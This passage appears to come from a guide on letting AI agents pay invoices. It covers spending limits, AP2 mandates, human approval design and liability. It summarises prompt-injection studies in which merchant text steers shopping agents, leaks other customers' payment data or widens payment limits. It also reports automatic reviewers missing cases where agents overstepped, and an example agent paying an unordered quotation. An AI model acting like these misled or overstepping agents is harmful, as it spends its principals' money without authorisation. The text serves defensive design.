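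If the weekly limit can only reset on a fixed day, adding a daily limit helps a little. With a limit of €1,500 a day, the agent could spend at most €3,000 on Sunday and Monday together. It could still spend €5,000 between Saturday and Tuesday, but the manager would have a working day to notice the spending.

Giving each agent its own limits multiplies the maximum, as with the two sub-agents that each had €320 to spend. If k agents each have a separate counter, together they can pay out

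k × min(N × p, B)

in a period, and twice that across a boundary between fixed periods. Three agents with the practice's limits could spend €7,500 in a week, or €15,000 around midnight on a Sunday.

Separate counters for each payee have the same effect. At the payments company Dakota, each payee has its own budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling. Adding a payee would therefore increase the total the agent can spend, even if nobody changed an existing budget, so Dakota requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an existing permission.

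When agents share a spending counter, the provider's software has to check the balance and deduct each payment in one indivisible step. Suppose €320 remains and two agents each request €300 at the same moment. If the software reads the balance for both requests before deducting either, it will approve both and spend €600. With a single step, it deducts the first €300 before checking the second request, when only €20 is left.

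### Virtual cards and recurring bank payments

A *virtual card* is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular use, usually with its own spending limit and expiry date. Many issuers can also restrict the card to one merchant or close it after one payment. To pay the smallest invoice, the practice could create a €420 card that the lab can charge only once.

A virtual card's limit should match the invoice, because the merchant initiates the charge. A lab with a €500 card on file could charge €500 for a €420 invoice. Limits on separate cards also add up, so ten cards with €1,000 limits put €10,000 at risk unless the issuer also limits the account as a whole. Virtual cards don't work if the lab accepts only bank transfers.

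In Britain, a customer can set limits on a series of bank transfers through a *variable recurring payment*, or VRP. As Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments* explains, the customer approves the arrangement once, and later payments within its limits go through without individual approval. Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents*, part of the official standard, sets out what the customer can agree to:

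- a maximum for each payment
- one or more limits on the total paid in a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year
- the account that receives the money
- start and end dates

The bank stores these limits in a separate consent record because OAuth scopes are too coarse to express them, according to Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile*. Under Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, the company that starts the payment must stay within the limits, and the bank must refuse any payment that doesn't. If an agent persuaded the first company to send too much, the bank would therefore still refuse the payment.

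A British dental practice could set a £1,000 cap and a £2,500 weekly limit. The standard lists no maximum number of payments, though banks may add their own limits for payments to other people and businesses. Open Finance UAE includes a maximum number among its parameters for recurring payments. Its absence from the British standard hardly matters for the dental practice, because the budget is the tighter limit.

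Payment limits under Open Banking UK apply to periods that either follow the calendar or start from the date of the consent, with no option for a rolling window. With either kind of period, an agent could spend the full limit just before one period ends and again just after the next begins. If a consent starts partway through a calendar period, the standard reduces the limit for that first period in proportion to the days left. A £2,500 weekly limit that begins on a Friday would allow three-sevenths of that amount, or about £1,071, by Sunday night.

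Open Banking UK also treats each consent separately, even when a customer gives the same company several consents to pay the same supplier, so two consents with £2,500 limits would allow £5,000. The limits cover only payments made under the consent. The £1,150 invoice exceeds the cap, so the practice would have to pay it by ordinary transfer, which would not reduce the agent's allowance. After all three invoices, the agent could still spend £1,470 that week instead of the £320 the practice intended.

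Refunds do not restore the allowance. If they did, a dishonest supplier could refund a payment and charge it again, and the bank would never notice the agent's unusual number of payments.

The consent can set a single reference for all payments or leave the reference open. It cannot require a different approved invoice number for each payment, so the bank would not detect if the same invoice were paid twice. The customer can cancel the arrangement at any time, but payments already on their way may still go through.

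Two restrictions might prevent the practice from using VRPs. Nine large banks have to offer them for *sweeping*, which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. Paying a lab is not sweeping, so using a VRP for it depends on commercial agreements. Open Banking UK also excludes accounts that need more than one person to authorise a payment. A practice whose bank requires both the owner and the manager to sign has stronger protection than most, but it could not use a VRP from that account.

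### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A bank limit provides little evidence of what the customer wanted to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds that evidence. Its central document is a *mandate*, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits. Version 0.2, from April 2026, supports purchases that an agent completes after the user has left.

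Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, will continue to standardise it. Firms that adopt v0.2 should therefore expect changes. The project's public code repository still hosts the latest version.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles.

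| Role | Main job | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, builds the order and pays | That it is not using one authorisation for several orders |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandates and obtains a signature | That the user has consented |
| Merchant | Signs the order and supplies the goods | The checkout mandate |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Supplies the means of payment | The payment mandate |
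| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | That the means of payment is valid for this order |

The trusted surface must not use a language model, since its purpose is to show the user exactly what the agent proposes. The other roles may use one, but ordinary software must do all the checking. One company may take on several or all of the five roles. That simplifies the system but removes much of the benefit of having separate parties check one another.

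AP2 has two types of mandate. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Each has a *closed* form, for one finished order, and an *open* form, which sets limits on future orders.

### Paying with the manager present or absent

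Suppose the lab lets customers settle invoices through an online checkout that supports AP2, and the manager is at the computer when the agent pays the €420 invoice. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes steps like these:

1. The lab creates and signs a checkout, which lists the items and the total.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the options the credential provider offers.
3. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a *hash* of the lab's checkout, a short code calculated from its contents.
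4. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the manager, who approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this payment.
6. The lab compares the checkout mandate with its own checkout, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same order.
7. The lab and the processor send back signed receipts.

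Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can attach the payment approval to a different order. Changing €420 to €620 in the checkout would change its hash, and the check would fail.

If the manager wants to leave before the invoice arrives, the order of events changes:

1. The manager approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, which might allow payments of up to €1,000 to the lab until Friday. Both include the agent's public key.
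2. Later, the lab signs a checkout for €420.
3. The agent fills in closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own private key.
4. The credential provider receives both forms of the payment mandate, checks that the payment is within the limits and issues a token.
5. The lab receives both forms of the checkout mandate and makes the same kind of check on the order.

If the merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the manager back to approve the closed mandates directly.

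AP2 allows a user's mandates to be signed either with the user's own key or, after the user consents, by the company that supplies the agent. In the second case, the merchant has to trust that company to have obtained the user's consent properly.

### Who checks which limit

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of limit, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight. The last column shows how the practice might use them in open mandates.

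| Limit | What it restricts | Checked by | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The seller | Merchant | The lab |
| Line items | The items and quantities | Merchant | The crowns on the order |
| Allowed payees | Who receives the money | Credential provider | The lab |
| Amount range | The size of one payment | Credential provider | Up to €1,000 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | Credential provider | On demand, at most five times |
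| Budget | The total across repeated payments | Credential provider | €2,500 |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account | Credential provider | The practice's business card |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Which company may start a bank payment | Credential provider | None needed for a card |
| Execution date | When the payment may happen | Credential provider | Monday to Friday |
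| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to | Credential provider | The mandate for the lab's order |

If a card network takes part, it also checks the payment limits. The lab checks the items, although it also profits from the sale. A dishonest lab could skip this check, and the credential provider might not notice, because its job is to check the payment. The signed records would help the practice complain afterwards.

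The practice could not use all these settings together. A checkout mandate with a list of items cannot cover several checkouts, so if the lab created a separate checkout for each invoice, the manager would have to sign three pairs of mandates or leave the items unspecified. Each payment mandate would also have its own budget, so three mandates with €2,500 budgets would allow €7,500 in total. The manager should therefore set each budget to the amount of its order.

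AP2's budget limits the total spent under one mandate and does not reset weekly, so the practice would need a new mandate every week to reproduce its weekly limit. The table sets recurrence to "on demand" because the "weekly" setting requires a gap between payments, which would prevent the agent from paying three invoices on one Monday.

The specification is also unclear about units. AP2 defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but its example uses 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, and its example budget is 1000.00. If one program wrote a €2,500 budget as 250000 cents and another read that number as euros, the budget would become €250,000. A firm should test this with its provider before signing anything.

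### Stopping an agent from using a mandate twice

A closed mandate contains the hash of one checkout, so the agent cannot use it for another. An open mandate is riskier because many checkouts could satisfy it. Tying an open mandate to the agent's key stops a thief from using a stolen copy, as it does with macaroons. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

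Neither measure prevents the agent itself from using one open mandate with two merchants at once. AP2 therefore forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless it has received a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent with permission to buy one box of gloves could order a box from each of five merchants, and each order would look valid to the merchant that received it.

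The AP2 specification treats agents as potential attackers, so it is odd to rely on the shopping agent to enforce a mandate's limits. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests keeping the agent's private key in ordinary software that checks each closed mandate before signing it. The model can then request a second order but cannot sign for it. It is safer still for the credential provider to keep its own count of payments, and the budget and recurrence limits already require a running total. That count must include payments from every agent that uses the mandate.

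Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also produces signed proof of what a user authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman, whose study of AP2 appears below, describe it as evidence for settling disputes after a purchase, not as a way to prevent the purchase. AP2 keeps similar evidence in its mandates and receipts, but also requires the merchant and credential provider to check the limits before payment goes through.

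AP2 suits online shops better than it suits the practice's current arrangement with the lab. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to a common standard for online checkouts, requires the seller to sign the price and the items. A lab that emails PDF invoices provides no such signature, so the practice would have to keep using bank limits and its own matching software.

### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

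*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested a shopping agent built on the first version's mandates. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, and had to find basketball shoes. When a merchant hid instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that merchant's product first in all ten trials. In ten trials without the attack, it never favoured an irrelevant product. In a separate test, a malicious user obtained another customer's data in two of ten trials.

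The signatures worked correctly throughout, because the attacks changed the agent's choices before anyone signed. The percentages are rough because they come from one shopping task with ten trials per condition, but a difference of ten out of ten versus none is unlikely to be due to chance.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to v0.2 across five ways of setting up the system. They gave each threat two ratings out of ten, one for conventional severity and one for features of agents that could make it worse. They averaged the two and multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks had only been shown in tests. A final score of 7.0 or more counted as high. For example, misleading an agent before it prepares a mandate was rated 8.3 and 6.5, which gives a final score of 7.2.

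Eight threats scored high in at least one architecture. The architecture affected the scores because it determines what an attacker can reach. Reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, because they could use the same authorisation at once.

Eight other raters applied the same method to some of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rating. The method is therefore fairly consistent, though a high score does not show how often an attack would happen.

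Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-scoring threats in five attacks on their own test system. In one, a user wanted a camera for at most $50, but a merchant's claims led the agent to propose a limit of $80 with no restriction on the payee. The user accepted this as a normal allowance for checkout costs, and the merchant charged $80. The attack also needed a badly changed approval rule inside the agent, so a misleading product page alone would not have been enough.

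The other four demonstrations exploited weaknesses around the mandates:

- A competitor made a payment provider act on its behalf through tools that they shared.
- A provider that served many merchants gave one of them a payment token belonging to another's customer.
- An attacker switched a connection to the older version of AP2, which has weaker protection against reuse.
- A fraudster supplied false risk information to avoid an extra identity check.

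No complete public AP2 system was available to test, and each attack depended on a particular implementation or configuration flaw. The results show what can go wrong in a careless deployment, but they don't measure how common such deployments are. Most of the remedies are ordinary precautions, such as keeping customers' data apart, refusing to fall back to an older version and accepting risk information only from a known source. Against the camera attack, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, flag a missing payee restriction and reject a limit higher than the user's own.

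### Binding the order to what the agent saw

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested three kinds of attack that relied on text written by merchants. The tests used the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify by default.

| What the merchant's text caused | Success rate | Effect of the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up another user's payment details | 90% | Blocked |
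| The order differed from what the user was shown | 56% | Blocked |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | 73.3% | Flagged for the user |

The proposed defence, A-VIP, is ordinary software that works alongside the mandates. It ties each search for payment details to the session that requested it, so the agent cannot name another customer's account. It also compares each line of the order with the listing the agent saw. These two checks blocked the first two attacks and raised no false alarms.

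The attack on product choice is harder to stop because it contains no instruction. The merchant makes a factual claim, for example about stock, and the agent draws the wrong conclusion. Software that compares the order with the listing finds nothing wrong, because the product and price match exactly. This attack worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, which suggests that training can help, but customers can't easily tell which models resist it.

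A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. Louck and colleagues find that stating a budget removes the burden of these extra confirmations. But a €100 budget would presumably let the agent choose a €95 product when a €60 one would have been enough.

They also found that the AP2 specification relies on limits to contain a misled agent, but its own sample agent for purchases with the user present left the list of limits empty. The software treated the empty list as having no violations. In these purchases the user sees the final order, so the user's attention is the main protection.

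Merchants have less room for this kind of persuasion in the lab job than in ordinary shopping. The practice has already chosen the crowns and agreed a price, so its software can compare the checkout with that order. An instruction such as "buy some good gloves" leaves the choice to the agent, and a merchant can influence that choice without breaking any limit.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but the document may still be a poor description of what the user wanted.

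Let W be the set of purchases the manager would accept and C the set that the open mandates allow. The merchant and credential provider can check that a purchase belongs to C. This guarantees a purchase the manager wants only if

C ⊆ W,

which means that the mandates allow nothing the manager would reject. Mandates that allow any payment of up to €1,000 to the lab fail this test. They would cover an €890 checkout for crowns that nobody ordered, and every signature on it would be genuine.

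Narrower limits bring C closer to W, but in AP2 the shopping agent drafts the mandates that set those limits. If the agent misreads an instruction or is misled by a web page, it can widen C before the manager signs. A mandate without a payee restriction, as in the camera attack, allows payments to anyone.

When the manager is present, C contains only one order, but the manager may not fully understand it. For example, the manager may approve a €610 checkout without remembering that the agreed price was €600.

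The practice's own check that the checkout matches the order is therefore most useful in the software that holds the agent's key, because that software can refuse to sign if the two differ.

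## When a person must approve

The practice's agent can pay two of the three lab invoices alone, but the €1,150 invoice is over its limit. That payment needs *step-up approval*, which means a person must give new consent before an operation above the agent's tier goes ahead. The practice's software has to hold the payment, ask the right person, and make sure the bank receives exactly the payment that person approved.

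### From request to payment

The lecture slides from UT Austin describe how a developer can build such an approval. For the €1,150 invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks to pay the invoice. The gateway finds that the amount is over €1,000 and holds the payment.
2. The gateway freezes the account number, amount and invoice number. It also notes what must still be true when the money leaves, such as that nobody has paid the order.
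3. The manager sees these details and approves or rejects the payment.
4. The gateway records who approved it and when, with a random number that makes the approval work only once.
5. Just before paying, the gateway checks that the details are the same and the conditions still hold. If not, it stops and prepares a new request.
6. Afterwards it stores the bank's own payment number and compares the bank's record with what the manager approved.

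The manager has to answer on a screen that the agent cannot operate, because the agent might otherwise approve the request itself. Hossen's browser agents approved an outside application's access from inside a user's signed-in session. The screen should also run on ordinary software, as AP2's trusted surface does.

In the slides, an approval lasts 15 minutes. A manager who is busy with patients may not see the request for two days, so the request and the approval need separate time limits. The request could wait until Thursday evening, while the approval would expire 15 minutes after the manager gave it.

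If nobody answers, the gateway can pass the request to a named deputy, such as the owner, but it should never send the payment without approval. Paying the lab late might cost a reminder fee, whereas paying a thief could cost the full €1,150.

### Tying the approval to one payment

The gateway can freeze the details by calculating a hash of them:

h = H(account number, €1,150.00, invoice 1044)

It recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to send, and pays only if the two hashes match. The manager has to approve any altered payment separately.

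European law has a similar rule, called *dynamic linking*. It applies when a customer confirms an online payment with strong authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication code works only once, and any change to the amount or the payee makes it invalid. The rule does not cover the invoice number.

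| Event after the approval | Single-use approval with the hash above | Dynamic linking |
|---|---|---|
| The amount rises to €1,180 | Needs new approval | Needs new approval |
| The account number changes | Needs new approval | Needs new approval |
| The agent substitutes another €1,150 invoice from the lab | Needs new approval | Approval still valid |
| The agent sends the payment twice | Second payment blocked | Second payment blocked |
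| The owner marks the invoice as disputed | Caught only by the final check | Approval still valid |

Dynamic linking is looser for batches, where the code covers the total and the payees but not each amount. If the manager approves €1,150 for the lab and €400 for the glove supplier in one batch, swapping the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged. The practice's own hash should therefore cover every line. Large batches are also hard to check, and one question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA) is how dynamic linking can work for a file with thousands of account numbers.

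The practice can't assume its bank will ask for approval. Banks may skip strong authentication for payees on a trusted list the customer has set up with them, and for some dedicated corporate payment systems. If the lab is on such a list, the bank could release the €1,150 without asking anyone, so the gateway has to enforce the practice's limit.

Existing products have failed to tie approvals to exact actions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories for three deployed products. In 12 of them, an action went beyond what the approval covered, and in the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change, such as a rewritten script. The paper proposes checking authority at the moment an action takes effect. When one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, the first would issue a single-use reservation for that exact action. Most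 banks can't accept such a reservation, so the practice has to rely on the gateway's final check.

In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, an approval is used up even if the approved call fails. This suits payments, because a payment that appears to have failed may have gone through with only its confirmation lost.

### A useful message and a useless one

Suppose the manager has already accepted the courier charge on the €610 invoice, and now receives this message:

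> The assistant wants to use send_payment. All checks passed.
>
> [Allow] [Always allow]

The message leaves out the amount and the payee, and the manager can't tell what the agent checked. The "Always allow" option would also turn one hurried answer into a standing permission. Real prompts are often little better. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

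A more useful message would be:

> Pay €1,150.00 to the dental lab?
>
> - Account ending 8603, on your payee list since March 2024
> - Invoice 1044, due Friday
> - Order 89: agreed price €1,150.00, crowns received last Thursday, no earlier payment
> - Needs your approval because it is over €1,000
> - Brings this week's payments to €2,180 out of €2,500
> - If nobody answers by 5 p.m. on Thursday, the payment will not go out
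>
> [Approve this payment] [Reject this payment] [Stop the lab job]

The gateway should fill in these lines from the payee list, the order records and the bank, without using the agent's summary. The two ways of refusing follow *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that people should be able to reject only the action or the whole approach as well. Stopping the whole job also prevents the agent from splitting the invoice into smaller payments.

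The manager must also be able to check the facts without going through the agent. That means opening the order in the ordering software, reading the account number on the bank's own page and, if in doubt, looking for the crowns in the delivery cupboard. A receptionist should record deliveries, because a "crowns received" entry isn't independent evidence if the agent wrote it.

Banks can help with one of these checks. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a name check on euro transfers since October 2025. The check compares the payee's name with the account number, so it could catch a thief's account number given under the lab's name, but it could not detect an invoice for dental crowns that nobody ordered.

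### When two people must agree

Many firms require one person to enter a large payment and another to release it, so that one careless or dishonest employee cannot send it alone. The second person adds much less protection if both read the same summary from the agent. At a dental practice, for example, the manager could confirm that the crowns have arrived while the owner compares the account number with an old bank statement.

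*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system with a stricter rule for agents that help run a cloud network. The agents can diagnose faults, but configuration changes go through *playbooks*, fixed procedures that people have reviewed in advance. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that approval process, no matter how good its record is.

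Opening a request doesn't approve it, but an agent that can open requests also chooses their timing, wording and number, and each approver may assume that the other has checked. Under the Microsoft rule, the practice's agent could tell the manager that €1,150 was due, but the manager would have to open the payment request, and so would have to think about the payment before the owner saw it. That is probably too much trouble for a €1,150 bill from a familiar lab, but it makes sense for a new X-ray machine.

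Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised changes in eight months and say the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. The agents had no permission to change the core platform or network devices directly, so the first result shows that the restrictions held, but not that the agents would have behaved well without them.

### How often people say yes

*Approval fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, is older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues summarise studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Research on security warnings also found that people notice a warning less after seeing it repeatedly.

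Agents can ask for permission much more often than a phone does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they pay attention to some requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

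Most of the commands behind a 97% approval rate were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

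Anthropic sells the software that these results favour. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so a dentist protecting the practice's bank account might do better than they did. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake when they started.

People may check permission requests less than they realize. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time.

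Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who are closer to a practice manager. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. Another group first set rules for categories such as spending and deleting, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an out-of-task action, this group approved it 66.8% of the time.

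| Unrequested purchase | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people who had set rules |
|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |

The money was imaginary, and some participants may simply have liked the assistant's ideas. The second column also includes only people whose rules led to a prompt. But the study shows that letting people write rules achieves little if most of the rules put off the decision.

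Prompts can also lead people to stop answering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

Tiers save the manager's attention for the payments that need it. In one task, the agent might open three invoices, look up three orders, search the bank transactions once and make three payments. The manager would get ten prompts if every call needed approval, but gets only one with the €1,000 limit.

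### What five products offered

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried the permission settings of the five commercial agents in their study. They found that the products tended to give users either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that were hard to inspect.

| Product | How it handled permission | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that needed permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
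| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | It could open Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | "Needs approval" did not always lead to a prompt |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files | Old sessions kept access that users could not withdraw in the app |
| Codex | Asked, with optional automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool in the session |

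The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft is easy to delete, but the same behaviour in a payment tool would be serious, because the manager would rely on an approval prompt that might never appear.

These products change quickly. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The practice should therefore keep its €1,000 limit in the gateway, where a change to an app's settings cannot remove it.

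### Letting software do the reviewing

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a second model that examines an agent's riskier tool calls. It sees the user's messages and the calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents a misled agent's explanations from swaying the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a document from reaching it directly. The reviewer also blocks attempts to change the agent's own permissions. If the reviewer refuses three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user. If it is running with no user to ask, the software shuts it down.

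In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but counted something else as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

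A later version of the software did much better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that a tester approved. The testers blocked only six that the software allowed, so adding a tired person would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

The lab payment is harder for an automatic reviewer to judge than a command that wipes a database. The command looks dangerous, but a reviewer that can't see the order can't tell a payment for crowns nobody ordered from any other payment to the lab. The practice could let an automatic reviewer refuse payments that the fixed rules allow, but it should not let one replace the manager's approval. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

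In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with automatic review. Without automatic review, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. A separate exercise with Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. Improvements to the automatic reviewer cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

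### Paying later unless someone objects

The gateway could notify the manager and pay on Thursday morning unless told to cancel, instead of waiting for approval. This avoids late payments, but it treats a lack of response as approval.

Suppose the manager reads a message about a payment in time with probability r and, having read it, recognises a bad payment with probability c. If payments need the manager's approval, a bad one goes out only when the manager reads the message and misses the problem, which has probability r(1 − c). If payments go out unless the manager cancels them, a bad one goes out with probability 1 − rc. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.5, these probabilities are 40% and 60%. The difference is always 1 − r, the probability that the manager doesn't read the message in time.

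A delay is therefore a poor substitute for approval of the €1,150 payment, but it is a useful extra safeguard for payments the agent may make alone. Holding the €420 and €610 payments overnight would give the manager a chance to cancel them.

According to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, the European Union's new payment rules require providers to be able to delay suspicious transactions and to let customers set their own limits. The European Parliament's vote on the rules is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026, and The Paypers expects most of the package to apply only from late 2028 or 2029.

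### Raising the limit after good work

After six months without a mistake, the manager may want to let the agent pay up to €2,000 without approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation.

A clean record is reasonable evidence that an agent rarely makes ordinary mistakes. If the agent has made 300 correct payments, its true error rate on similar payments is probably below about 1%. But the record may contain no attacks, in which case it is almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

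Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains an attack and the agent falls for half of these attacks. Over 200 invoices, the chance of no successful attack is (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰, or about 90%, so a badly vulnerable agent would usually have a perfect record. The real chance of missing the vulnerability could be higher, because an attacker can wait to send a false invoice until they learn that the practice has raised its limit.

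Before raising the limit, the practice should test the agent in a copy of the system that cannot move money, using false invoices, changed account numbers and hidden instructions. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because the agent's earlier record came from the previous model. The tests cannot cover attacks that nobody thought of, so the payee list and weekly limit should stay in place even if the agent does well.

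Software should not raise the limit just because the manager keeps clicking "approve". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. If the software raised the limit after ten hurried approvals, an eleventh payment that the manager might have rejected could go through without a prompt.

### Who may change the tiers

At the practice, the owner should set the limits and the manager should approve payments within them. A manager who could do both might raise the €1,000 limit to stop the prompts. The manager should be able to lower a limit or suspend the agent at any time, because a mistaken reduction only delays some bills.

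Larger organisations can separate these jobs in software. In Malik and colleagues' system, the team responsible for each tool writes its access rules, and a reviewer must approve every change. Anthropic lets administrators fix the default permission mode for a whole organisation. European law requires banks to use strong authentication whenever a customer creates or changes a list of trusted payees.

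Temporary increases should expire automatically. In the Microsoft system, elevated access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours. If the dental practice needs a €2,000 limit while the manager is on holiday, the owner can set it to return to €1,000 on the day the manager comes back.

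## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a glove supplier emails the practice a quotation for €900. Nobody at the practice has ordered any gloves, but the agent mistakes the quotation for an invoice. The supplier is on the payee list, the amount is under €1,000 and the practice has paid little else that week. The gateway checks only those limits, so the payment goes through.

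The software's limits allowed this payment, but the manager had told the agent to pay only invoices that match an order. Whether the payment was legally authorised is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether the practice is claiming against its bank, the supplier or the company that provides the agent.

The practice's own limits can also be stricter than the legal ones. If the agent bypassed the gateway and sent €1,150 without approval, it would break the practice's rule, but a bank that did not know about the rule might still have good grounds for charging the practice's account.

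### Giving an agent the login to a personal account

American law has separate rules for consumer transfers, credit cards and business transfers. Regulation E, which governs consumer transfers, covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover the practice's business account, but it would apply if the dentist let the same agent pay $900 from a personal account.

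The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the account holder gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the account holder gave a card, password or other means of access, until the account holder tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Until then, the account holder is fully liable if a relative or co-worker given access exceeds their authority.

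The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes an AI agent, but that probably doesn't help the dentist. Either the company behind the agent made the transfer, and the dentist gave that company the login, or the agent is only the dentist's tool and the dentist made the transfer. A law-firm guide on Mondaq likewise describes the position between customer and bank as largely settled. Customers who give credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

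Prompt injection is a harder case. A transfer counts as unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access through fraud. An attacker who hides instructions in a quotation never gets the password, so the dentist would have to persuade a court that tricking the agent is equivalent to getting the password by fraud. The court's decision could make a large difference to the dentist's loss. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50.

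### Apparent authority to use a credit card

The Truth in Lending Act, through Regulation Z, limits the liability of cardholders, including businesses, for unauthorised use. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing if someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card. A card issuer may agree on higher liability for unauthorised use only with an organisation that has ten or more employee cards.

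Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. *Actual authority* is permission the cardholder gave. *Implied authority* covers whatever reasonably goes with that permission, such as paying the delivery charge on an order. *Apparent authority* arises when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to believe the user may act for the cardholder. State law determines whether a user has any of these.

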